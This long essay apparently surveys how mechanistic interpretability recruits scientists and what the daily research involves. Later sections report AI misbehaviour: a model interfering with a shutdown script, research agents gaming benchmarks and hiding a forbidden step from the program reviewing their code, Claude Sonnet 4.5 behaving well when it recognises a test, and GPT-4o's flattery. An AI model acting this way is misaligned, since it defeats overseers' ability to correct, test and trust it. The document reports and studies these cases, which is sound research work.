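Olah expected more resistance when he spoke to researchers in February 2023. He opened the talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, with what he called an awkward subject. A colleague of many years had once told him, matter-of-factly, that all interpretability research was bullshit, and Olah suspected that other people thought so too. Anyone who held that view would not believe the rest of the talk, so he invited them to argue with him afterwards instead of trying to change their minds from the stage.

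Doubting interpretability is different from doubting the catastrophe argument, since someone can be terrified of AI and still think research on neurons is worthless. The natural-science pitch has to address doubts about interpretability first, because few scientists will join a field for the pleasure of discovery if they think its discoveries are imaginary. In the 2021 interview, Olah said such doubt was one reason he and his colleagues had been so rigorous about small circuits.

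He then recommended superposition as a problem worth working on, saying that it takes little computing power to study and has a rich mathematical structure. His example was an experiment with artificial features, which researchers know exactly because they made them. When the features are nearly always present, a network with two dimensions stores only two of them. As the features become rarer, the network stores more, eventually reaching five.

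Fitting five features into two dimensions makes the network's readings less accurate. Five evenly spaced arrows on a plane are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at full strength, its own arrow reads 1, but the two neighboring arrows each read 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, although their features are absent. The other two read −0.81, which becomes zero. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from everything, but this lowers the true reading to 0.69. Three features in the same space avoid this problem as long as only one is present at a time. Representing five is worthwhile only if they rarely occur together.

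Olah said that in such experiments the features form regular geometric solids, which nobody would have expected. A mathematician could enjoy this problem without having an opinion about AI risk.

Olah brought up safety within the first three minutes of the talk, saying that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety might depend on solving superposition. He didn't explain why until more than 20 minutes had passed. Ideally, people could say that a model will never deliberately do some harmful thing, whatever the situation. His best guess was that they would have to show that no feature in the model takes part in doing it. They can't show this if superposition might be hiding a feature that is almost never active. A mathematician who likes the geometry and an engineer who fears the model would therefore want to solve the same problem, which makes the talk a particularly good version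 of the pitch.

Olah ended by saying that safety mattered to him, but that he found it "most emotionally motivating" to believe that networks are full of beautiful structure for anyone willing to look. He admitted that this belief was perhaps only "semi-rational".

### One paragraph in an essay about danger

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei relies on risk far more. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. He thinks systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to have no idea how such systems work. He expects interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but thinks that might be too late.

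The appeal to scientists is one paragraph near the end. Amodei tells academics that interpretability has "the flavor of basic science" and that they can study many parts of it without much computing power. He tells scientists in other fields that it offers rich data, exciting new methods and enormous practical value. He then mentions that Anthropic's interpretability team is hiring.

Amodei's paragraph would still make sense if he had cut everything about catastrophe, but it would lose its urgency. Basic science can usually wait, and the race is his main reason for wanting people to join now. He also gives practical reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Lenders, for example, can't use an AI system to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. AI has also become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't learn biology from the patterns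 it uses. A biologist might join to find out what such a model knows about proteins, much as Olah hoped to learn about the world through microscope AI.

### What the surveys asked

To find out whether the pitch works, someone would have to ask interpretability researchers why they joined the field and how worried they were about AI at the time. No well-known survey seems to have done this, though several come close.

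Field surveyed AI experts, comparing safety researchers, academics and people in industry, to learn which safety arguments persuade people that AI is dangerous. Field did not examine what might persuade them to study neural networks, but the same method would be a good way to test the natural-science pitch, by showing it to some of the respondents.

*From Insights to Actions* gathered 138 survey responses between March and June 2024 from people who work on natural language processing, about 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. The questions were about how interpretability research influences the rest of the field. The answers can show whether people find this research valuable, but not whether they want to work on it.

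*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. The reported results concern the methods they use and how they check their explanations. Eighteen used models simple enough for people to understand directly, and nine of those used nothing else. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some of the nine seem to have answered instead about whether the explanations were useful to experts, and none mentioned a quantitative measure. These answers give some information about their standards of evidence but none about what attracted them to the subject.

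Interviews can explore motives in more depth. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on a loose set of conversations with people in the field, but it cautions that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI threatens humanity's existence. It therefore leaves out the people the pitch is meant to reach. A few interviewees objected to the interview project itself because they thought people in AI safety spend too much time theorising about how their work will make a difference. They accepted the danger, at least in part, but wanted to think about it less when choosing what to do. The natural-science pitch might suit them, but they aren't the skeptics it seems most needed for.

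None of these four sources separates curiosity from concern about risk as a reason for joining. Even a survey designed to do so would need careful wording, because both curious and worried researchers might naturally answer, "I want to know what is going on inside these models."

### A few careers

Josh Batson comes closest to the recruit Hubinger described. He trained in pure mathematics, then worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute, before moving to Anthropic, where he leads the work on circuits. He talks like a curious scientist. In his Stanford lecture, he recalled that his team had found a feature that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, its name in several languages, and a description of driving from San Francisco to Marin. The team was happy but also dissatisfied, because it didn't know how the model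 recognised the bridge or what it did with the information.

This shows what Batson enjoys about the work, but not why he took the job. His warning to the students about mistakes that people can no longer check also expresses concern about risk, though the risk is milder than extinction. A background in biology or mathematics doesn't make someone indifferent to AI catastrophe, and biologists who move to an AI company may have been among the most worried people in their old laboratories.

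Olah's career shows how hard the two motives are to separate. In 2012 he took a $100,000 fellowship that encourages young people to go straight into research or business, and he never got a degree. He worked at Google Brain, led the interpretability team at OpenAI, and then helped start Anthropic. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on how AI systems might go wrong. For years he has spoken about both beauty and danger, often in the same talk. But he is the main author of the pitch, so he hardly counts as someone it recruited.

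Neel Nanda's testimony suggests the opposite, since he has said he would leave interpretability if he didn't think it reduced the danger. That explains why he stays, but he might have had additional reasons for starting. Unlike all three, the neuroscientist who wrote about Olah's Cosyne keynote was still more interested in worms, despite agreeing that language models are well worth studying. Scientists can accept all the pitch's claims about networks without changing fields.

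Four people are too few to show how common any of these motives is, especially since two of them are prominent advocates of the field. A biologist who joined out of curiosity and has worked quietly since would be much harder to find.

### Pay, prestige and earlier worries

Concern about risk is the most obvious rival explanation for why researchers join. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists "strong motivation towards AI safety" among the features that distinguish mechanistic interpretability from related research. If most of the field's researchers were already worried about risk, the natural-science pitch may only have helped them choose among several kinds of safety work. The pitch would still have been useful to the field, but it would not have brought in people from outside AI safety.

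Concern about catastrophe can also develop after someone joins the field. The same review notes that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blog posts and reading lists, and it cites several by Olah and Nanda. Someone who came to these out of curiosity would soon read about the dangers of AI, and might adopt the views of new colleagues. Two years later, this person could sincerely name safety as the main reason for joining. A survey of current researchers would then underestimate how many the natural-science pitch had brought in.

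People were studying the insides of language models before the safety community took up the subject seriously. In the 2021 interview, Olah mentioned a significant group who studied a language model called BERT and named their subject "BERTology". These researchers show that a field can attract many capable people without the catastrophe argument. But many of them also joined without Olah's pitch, because the models were interesting or because language models had become the main subject in their departments.

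Jobs have also become easier to find. Olah called his approach "pretty niche" in 2021. By 2025 Amodei pointed to teams at several major AI companies, as well as start-ups, nonprofits and academic groups. A neuroscientist on a temporary contract might take one of these jobs for its security, and AI companies have far more money than most neuroscience departments. Prestige could also draw researchers, because a discovery about a famous commercial model usually attracts more attention than one about a mouse.

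One person can have several of these motives. A neuroscientist might want to leave a badly paid job, find the science fascinating, and feel slightly uneasy about AI. Judging the effect of the natural-science pitch requires knowing whether that person would have moved into interpretability without it.

### How to find out

Organisations that hire or train interpretability researchers could start by asking applicants, before they arrive, how likely they think a catastrophe is, which articles or talks led them to apply, and what other work they could get and at what salary. An independent group should collect the answers and keep them from the people who select applicants, because applicants will otherwise say what they think the organisation wants to hear. Asking the same people again two years later would show how far their views had changed.

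If the pitch works as its advocates hope, many recruits should have had little fear of catastrophe when they applied, and some should have turned down better-paid jobs. There should be few such people if prior concern explains most recruitment. A study of this would also have to include scientists who considered the field and decided against it. Without them, we couldn't tell whether unworried people join more often after hearing the pitch or just make up a large share of the scientists who hear it.

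An experiment would give a clearer answer. A university could send a job advertisement to scientists in other fields, with each scientist randomly assigned one of three versions: a plain description of the job, one that presents networks as a new object of discovery, or one that warns of catastrophe. The job and salary would be the same in every version, so any reliable difference in applications would come from the wording. If the researchers measured each scientist's concern about AI beforehand, they could also see whether the discovery version works better on those with little concern.

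Such an experiment would have to be large. If 1% of readers applied after seeing the plain advertisement and 2% applied after seeing the natural-science version, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Testing three versions would take almost 7,000 people, about five times the attendance at Cosyne, and the researchers would then have to wait to see who stayed.

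A cheaper study could begin with the members of Distill's open chat channel, since *Zoom In* invited readers to join it without citing AI risk. Some members will have known about Olah's concerns anyway, and after more than five years, members' memories won't be entirely reliable. But they could still say what they hoped to find, whether they were worried about AI at the time, and what they did next.

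## What recruits expect of the work and what they find

The pitch also gives the scientists it attracts some idea of how they will spend their days, though nobody has promised them a particular routine. *Zoom In* asked what would happen if people spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, so recruits may expect to observe a single neuron patiently. Olah's comparison with neuroscience suggests that experiments will be quick and cheap. Both Olah, in his 2023 talk, and Amodei told newcomers that some of the field's problems need little computing power. The story of Hooke's cell implies that describing something new earns credit. And because researchers found the high-low frequency detectors without looking for them, recruits may expect to be free to follow up on surprises.

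Nobody seems to have published time diaries from the field, so the best evidence about the daily work comes from people who do it or hire for it. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and wrote the guide partly for people who might apply to his own mentoring programme, so it describes what he thinks newcomers should do, which may differ from what most researchers do.

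### An ordinary project

Nanda divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing a hypothesis and writing up the result. One of his exercises is small enough to show how these fit together. The question is whether a language model represents happiness as a direction in its activity. A researcher has another model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to GPT-2, records the activations in a middle layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

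v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

The result, v, is a steering vector. While GPT-2 generates new text, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations, so that h becomes h + αv. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) on happy prompts and (1, 2) on sad ones. Then v is (2, −1), and if α is 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). Another language model rates how happy the generated text sounds.

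The code is short, but small details can spoil the result. The activations at the first token of a prompt are often abnormally large, so the researcher has to leave them out. The effect also varies a lot with α, so the researcher has to try several values. They then have to read the output, because when α is too large the model may produce nonsense that still scores as cheerful.

Even if the ratings rise, the vector might represent something else, such as exclamation marks, if the happy prompts contained more of them. The researcher can test this with new prompts that match in punctuation. Any vector of that length might change the text as much, so the researcher can also try a random one. Simply asking for cheerful text might work better, which the researcher can check by changing the instruction. Nanda advises people to spend five minutes listing the ways a hypothesis could be false before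 they test it.

Nanda cites RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors said it relied on a meaningful direction, but researchers later found that a random vector worked just as well, because any sufficiently large vector disrupted the model.

Nanda says that exploration often takes more than half of a project, and researchers spend much of it trying to work out what is going on. He thinks researchers should aim for a new plot every few minutes when experiments run fast. He tells his students to start writing about a month before a conference deadline. On a three-month project, that would mean six or seven weeks of exploring, two or three of testing a definite hypothesis, and four of writing. Testing and writing overlap in practice, because people often notice a missing experiment only when they try to write up the others.

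Researchers write code in every phase of the work. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* says that every member of the team "writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results". Applicants must know Python. Anthropic also looks for a strong record of research in any field and some earlier work on interpretability, but it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. A biologist who knows Python could therefore apply without having worked on interpretability, but would probably compete with people who have. Coding has become easier. Nanda found his students strikingly better than those of six months earlier and credited much of the improvement to AI coding tools, though he advises people to rewrite the most important experiments by hand before publishing.

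### Patience and when to give up

The curve-detector team spent months on ten neurons. Newcomers who follow Nanda's advice would rarely spend that long on one project. He advises them to start with throwaway projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks, changing projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. He also advises anyone who has learned nothing new in two days to seriously consider doing something else.

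This advice is for beginners, who can't yet tell which oddities deserve months of attention. But Nanda also thinks the field has moved on from some kinds of patient work. Researchers used to publish the circuit behind a single behaviour, but he now considers this too little for a paper unless the circuit reveals something deeper about the model. By that standard, a careful account of the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 would not be enough on its own. He also warns against studying small networks trained on artificial tasks, including those in his own earlier work, because he doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real models.

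The models that researchers study also go out of date. In September 2025 Nanda recommended the Qwen3 family of models and warned that the best choice "changes a lot". A geneticist can study the same species of fly for a whole career, but someone who spends two years on one language model may finish when few people still use it. Whether the findings apply to its successors depends on universality.

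In its advertisement, Anthropic invites applicants to think of the work as the biology or neuroscience of neural networks, done with microscopes the team builds. Further down, Anthropic says it values impact over work on "smaller and more specific puzzles", a phrase that fairly describes the study of ten curve detectors. That passage describes the whole company, and the same words appear in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, so it may reveal little about how the interpretability team works. Lindsey and colleagues did follow a single addition feature into references to the journal *Polymer*, but they did this within a large shared project, after colleagues had built the tools.

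The job still includes close observation, but on a smaller scale. Nanda calls reading one's data a fantastic use of time, partly because the data are often bad. He also wants papers to include randomly chosen examples, so that readers see more than the most attractive cases.

### Quick experiments, slow conclusions

Neuroscientists who expect easier experiments will mostly get them, because researchers can rerun a model under identical conditions with one small piece altered, which nobody can do with a human brain. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described activation patching, a standard way to find where a model stores a fact. A researcher asks a model which sport Michael Jordan played and records its activations, then asks about Babe Ruth and replaces the activations in one part of the model with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part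 probably carries the information.

Interpreting the result takes longer. Nanda's example is a well-known paper in which David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome. The edit seemed to have changed a fact the model used in its reasoning, not just a phrase it repeated.

Nanda compares the model's memory for facts to a database. An editor could delete the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and write a new one, or leave the old record in place and add ten new ones that override it. Later work pointed to the second explanation. When a prompt said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. Nanda still admires the paper and thinks it showed that models have rich internal structure. The difference between deleting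 a fact and suppressing it matters to a developer who wants to release a model that knows nothing about bioweapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of open problems helps explain why such mistakes are hard to avoid. They divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. None of these steps has a settled method. Researchers disagree about what the right parts are, descriptions based on a few examples can fail on others, and researchers rarely have the true answer to check against. Nanda, a co-author, tells newcomers not to defer to the review too much, because opinionated people wrote their own sections. He also says that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is surely "substantially false".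 Anthropic warns applicants in its advertisement that the first textbook is years away.

Sometimes a quick experiment settles a question. Nanda and his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan investigated a report that a model resisted being shut down. The model was working through ten maths problems when it learned that a script would soon turn it off, and it sometimes interfered with the script. This looked like self-preservation, but when Rajamanoharan read the model's chain of thought, he found that the model was trying to finish the task. In some cases it had guessed that the script was the real puzzle.

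The two researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, its resistance fell to zero. The model also complied when they said they would delete it and install a better one after the task. Nanda had thought the original result might be real, while his manager had always found it boring. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done the study with an open model, outside a big company.

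The study took as little time and as few resources as a recruit could hope for, but nobody looked inside the network. Nanda called that "slightly embarrassing" for the field's more elaborate techniques, and it might disappoint someone who came to study neurons.

Models that reason at length before they answer also make some experiments harder. Most of the field's techniques follow one pass through the network, which produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, choosing each partly at random and then using it as input for the next. A researcher can trace how "Dallas" leads to "Austin" within one pass. Studying a conclusion that depends on a sentence 2,000 tokens earlier takes other methods, such as deleting the sentence and having the model rewrite everything after it many times.

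### What a researcher can reach from a laptop

The computing power a project needs depends mainly on the size of the model. Each weight usually takes up two bytes of memory. A model with 2 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. A model with 405 billion needs about 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, and recording activations takes more memory still.

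Much of the literature concerns models at the small end of this range. Nanda has beginners practise on GPT-2 and recommends a free software library for models of up to about 9 billion weights. Researchers without their own hardware can make attribution graphs for a 2-billion-weight model on a public website. Nanda advises newcomers against training cross-layer transcoders, which takes too much computing power, and against working with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token but need memory for all of them.

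Academics have built a shared service for larger models, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It hosts large models whose developers have published the weights, and researchers can use them free of charge. Northeastern University developed NDIF in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

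*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service works. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop in much the same code as for a small local model, for example "run this prompt, double these activations in layer 40, and return the answer". NNsight records the steps as an intervention graph instead of running them at once, and sends the graph to a server where the model is already loaded. Many people share that copy of the model, so nobody has to pay for eleven processors to run one prompt. One of the models that Nanda mentions on the service has 405 billion weights.

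The arrangement also restores some of the shared familiarity that Olah's colleagues had when they all knew InceptionV1, but it limits researchers to the models on the server. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to join a trial of loading other models on request, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints would suit anyone who liked Olah's idea of studying a network's developmental anatomy.

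NDIF's developers have also presented the project to neuroscientists. The abstract of *NDIF* (2026), written for a neuroscience conference, begins by noting that researchers still can't record or alter the activity of a whole brain in fine detail. It offers artificial networks as a substitute, and says that most studies of them use small models because computing is expensive. Like Olah's list of advantages, the abstract makes its case without mentioning catastrophe.

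A free server doesn't let researchers study the internals of the most capable commercial models. NDIF points out that the companies selling access to these models let customers send prompts and read answers, but not look inside. An outsider could not have repeated the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, however much computing power they had.

Work inside such a company also requires engineering on a different scale. In its advertisement for research engineers, Anthropic asks for at least five to ten years of experience building software, and one sample project is a system to collect and shuffle petabytes of activations. To use invented round numbers, if a layer has 10,000 activations of two bytes each per token, a billion tokens produce 20 terabytes, and fifty such layers produce a petabyte. The advertised salary range, $315,000 to $560,000, is the same for engineers and scientists, which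 suggests how much the company depends on this work.

Researchers can still make discoveries with few resources, but mostly about small or open models. This hardly limits a mathematician who studies the geometry of superposition, but someone who wants to know why a particular commercial model deceives its users needs a job or a formal arrangement with the company that built it.

### Who gives credit

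The field gives some credit for modest findings. Anthropic publishes collections of small updates alongside long papers in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and it advertises for research scientists who like writing up their results "even when they're null". Nanda says public work is the best credential a newcomer can have, whether they are in a famous doctoral programme or working alone. He also thinks interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do. That may help recruits who want to join the field, but a biology department may still want peer-reviewed papers when it decides on tenure.

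Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, collected other researchers' objections to the field for a meeting of academic and industry researchers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that people in the field are used to reactions "from skepticism to dismissal". Some critics think no useful explanation of a large network is possible. Potts replies that biologists don't give up on organisms, which are harder to study than a system people built. This reply uses the natural-science pitch as a defence, and it has the same weakness, because having built a system doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it.

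Another objection is that AI is a branch of engineering, where results matter and understanding is optional. Potts answers that engineers need understanding too, as structural engineers need models of wind shear. He also lists cases where understanding a model helped people build a better one. For example, the discovery of induction heads and close study of how transformers track word order both influenced the design of later models.

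The second example is less convincing as a defence of the field. Potts counts free-form, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, which would include the work of almost any engineer who examines a model before improving it. A recruit who has spent months on one circuit can't take much comfort from the success of such a broad activity.

Potts considers the objection about safety the hardest to answer. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible, and no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning. Potts wrote that he still had no success story.

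Potts wants fewer skeptical reactions and more of his "smartest colleagues" in the field. To get them, he proposes deeper theory, analyses of phenomena people care about, more improvements to models, and a move away from AI safety as the field's main purpose. The move away from safety suits recruits who are not motivated by the risk of catastrophe. The calls for analyses people care about and for improvements to models suit them less, because both require more than an accurate description of what is inside a network. Potts is one enthusiast reporting the reactions he meets, so this is weak evidence of what hiring committees think. But he doesn't suggest that description is enough, even though he has good reason to want it to be.

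### Following a surprise

Nanda encourages people to write down everything that puzzles them, and he thinks exploration should eventually feel like play. He also says that curiosity will often lead beginners astray, and that a common mistake is concentrating on one random anomaly. In *My research process*, he says researchers must be "ruthless" about dropping less promising directions, but warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing.

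This advice can be hard to apply, because the high-low frequency detectors also began as an anomaly and turned out to be simple. Nanda's rules of thumb depend on whether someone is still learning, so they would have supported continuing that investigation. They would give less support for pursuing a surprise that takes three months to make sense.

Researchers' freedom also depends on who funds the work. An independent researcher can drop everything to study an odd neuron, but may need a grant or a mentor within months and has to have something to show for the time. An academic usually has longer but must think about publishing papers. Anthropic's advertisement says that frequent discussions ensure that people are "pursuing the highest-impact work at any given time". Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has moved to projects it can test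 against safety problems. Employees can still follow up on surprises, but they will probably have to explain to colleagues why a surprise matters.

### When an AI system runs the experiments

Language models have helped researchers examine neural networks for several years. For example, they wrote the feature descriptions that Heap and colleagues tested. By September 2025, according to Nanda, simple AI agents could also win auditing games, in which someone gives a model a hidden property and others try to discover it. One of his students took a day to build an agent that could investigate how two models differ. Nanda added that such agents would only get better.

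*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measures how well AI agents can do a neighbouring kind of research. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to retrain small open models to remove ten faults, such as deception, flattery and made-up claims. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The study concerns training, not interpretability, but much of the routine is the same: reading papers, choosing an idea, writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next.

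Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the score for each was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For example, a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3. This stopped agents from earning a high total by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

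For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the people cost $150 an hour.

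Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The people could not see how their ideas performed and try again, and the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that people will at least choose the direction. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, others built training data to imitate the test, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

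The agents in this study were chasing benchmark scores, the style of research that *Zoom In* hoped to get away from. No comparable score measures whether an explanation of a neuron is true. If a laboratory told agents to maximise the usual interpretability score, they might find thousands of well-described features that reveal little about what a model learned, since random networks can score about as well as trained ones. An agent could still make a prediction about a circuit, edit the weights and report whether the prediction failed. That kind of test should be easier to automate safely, though a person would have to check that the prediction was demanding.

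*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can look compelling and still contain serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. It argues that this could happen even without sabotage by the agents, because important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. Some parts of explaining a network are similar, such as deciding what to call a feature. The Eiffel Tower edit looked right until somebody asked about Obama, though the people who made it were capable and had no wish to deceive.

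Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, leave agents to find promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An interpretability researcher working this way would decide which behaviour needs explaining and what evidence would count against an explanation. Some recruits will prefer this scientific work to writing code, but others came because they wanted to examine networks closely. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand to see what made a curve detector respond, a job that researchers would now be tempted to give to a model. Someone who would have enjoyed that job can still do it, but may find it harder to justify the hours.

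Agents could also help people who work alone. For a few dollars an hour, an agent could let a biologist with an odd idea and no engineering team try experiments that once required a laboratory's programmers. The biologist would still need access to the model's internals, which an agent can't provide if the company keeps the weights private.

### Where each expectation holds

There seems to be no survey of whether the work matched researchers' expectations, so the judgements about who gets what they hoped for are inferences from guides, job advertisements and a few first-person accounts.

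| Expectation | What supports it | What contradicts it | For whom it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient observation of one specimen | Reading examples closely is still basic to the work, and shared servers let many people study the same model. | Newcomers learn to change projects every week or two, models go out of date, and finding a circuit may no longer be enough for a paper. | Academics with secure funding have the best chance. Laboratory employees can do it within a team's larger project. Independent researchers can seldom afford it for long. |
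| Quick and cheap experiments | Activation patching and changes to a prompt can give an answer within minutes. | Plausible explanations often fail later, and models that reason at length need slower methods. | All three, although laboratory employees may first have to learn a large shared body of code. |
| Findings that need little compute | Small models run on ordinary hardware, and academic servers host much larger open ones free of charge. | Outsiders can't inspect commercial models, and the largest studies need petabytes of data and experienced engineers. | Academics and independent researchers, if small or open models can answer their question. Laboratory employees have the compute but also the engineering that comes with it. |
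| Credit for describing something new | The field reads informal reports, values null results and hires people on the strength of public work. | Critics want better models or safer ones, and even supporters advise newcomers to offer more than a description. | Independent researchers who want to enter the field, and laboratory employees whose team publishes small findings. Academics depend on their department. |
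| Freedom to follow a surprise | Experienced researchers treat curiosity as part of exploration, and several well-known findings began as oddities. | Mentors warn beginners about chasing anomalies, and companies choose projects for their impact. | Independent researchers while their money lasts, and academics between deadlines. Laboratory employees have to persuade their colleagues. |

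## When curiosity and usefulness point to different research

The natural-science pitch invites people to study whatever interests them inside a network, but many of the organisations that pay for the research want it to make AI safer. Amodei appeals to both motives in the same essay. For a long time few people had to choose between the two, because they expected full reverse engineering to serve both. Someone who could explain every part of a network would satisfy their curiosity and also know whether the network contained anything deceptive.

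This depends on researchers finishing the work in time, and in July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer expected them to. He had moved from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda thought it was probably too popular compared with other safety work.

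That winter, his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announces that the team has given up on complete reverse engineering and urges researchers who share its goals to join it. The alternative is pragmatic interpretability, in which people choose and check projects by how much they help with a stated safety goal. The team's goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

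### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged them by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much more useful that made the autoencoders. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year.

The researchers learned more once they applied the autoencoders to a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and flags the prompt if the total is above zero.

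Prompts unlike those in the training data are the hardest for a probe to classify. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data is also rude, and that one activation is 1 for harmful prompts, another is 1 for rude ones, and both are otherwise 0. A probe that weights each activation by 0.5, adds a constant of −0.75 and flags positive scores would flag a rude, harmful prompt, which scores 0.25, but miss a polite request for help with a poisoning, which scores −0.25. If an autoencoder had a feature that was active for all harmful prompts and no others, a probe that used only that feature would flag both.

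The team therefore expected probes built on autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, but these probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly disappointing results. Autoencoders looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods could match them. The two studies share some researchers, including Nanda, so they aren't fully independent. Bias against the tool seems unlikely, though, because the researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that promising results kept disappearing whenever they found a stronger method for comparison.

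Sparse autoencoders have done better in some studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier work in which their features helped remove bias from a classifier and, when labelled examples were scarce, helped control a model's output. It adds that each of these studies examined a single case. Google DeepMind mentions another study in which autoencoders were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

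The team still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Autoencoders therefore work best for the open-ended exploration a curious scientist would want to do, and worst when a researcher can already name the concept. But networks with random weights also yield features that look meaningful, so each discovery still needs its own test.

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the team an unusually clear example of success without deep understanding. The model's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's group made a steering vector from one prompt that implied a test and another that implied a real user. When they subtracted the vector while the model ran, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no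 better than the vector from this single pair of prompts.

The 8% should be interpreted with care, because the subtraction might cause misbehaviour directly instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but says researchers should check. The result is useful even though it doesn't explain how Sonnet recognises a test, which a scientist might find the most interesting question.

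### A distant goal and a test for today

The DeepMind team organises its research around a North Star, a goal that would help AGI go well if achieved. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the North Star. Suppressing Sonnet's awareness of being tested was one such task.

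A proxy task is useful only if success on it is good evidence of progress toward the ultimate goal. A lie detector might get a perfect score on a test where lying models write "I should lie now", and still miss a model that lies more carefully.

Some proxy tasks test understanding. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and challenge another to find it, or researchers can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. *Zoom In* similarly calls for falsifiable claims, but the team also wants evidence that doesn't consist only of statements about features. The team would be more impressed to learn that a vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail than to learn that a feature has causal effects and seems to represent testing. Most of the evidence for curve detectors would count for little by this standard, because it concerns what neurons respond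 to and how they connect.

Google DeepMind still allows research driven by curiosity. Its researchers may start without a proxy task if they choose a setting where useful discoveries seem likely, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception. They then explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before looking for a task that tests whether their findings are real. If they can't find one, the team recommends that they usually move on, and that they extend the period at most once.

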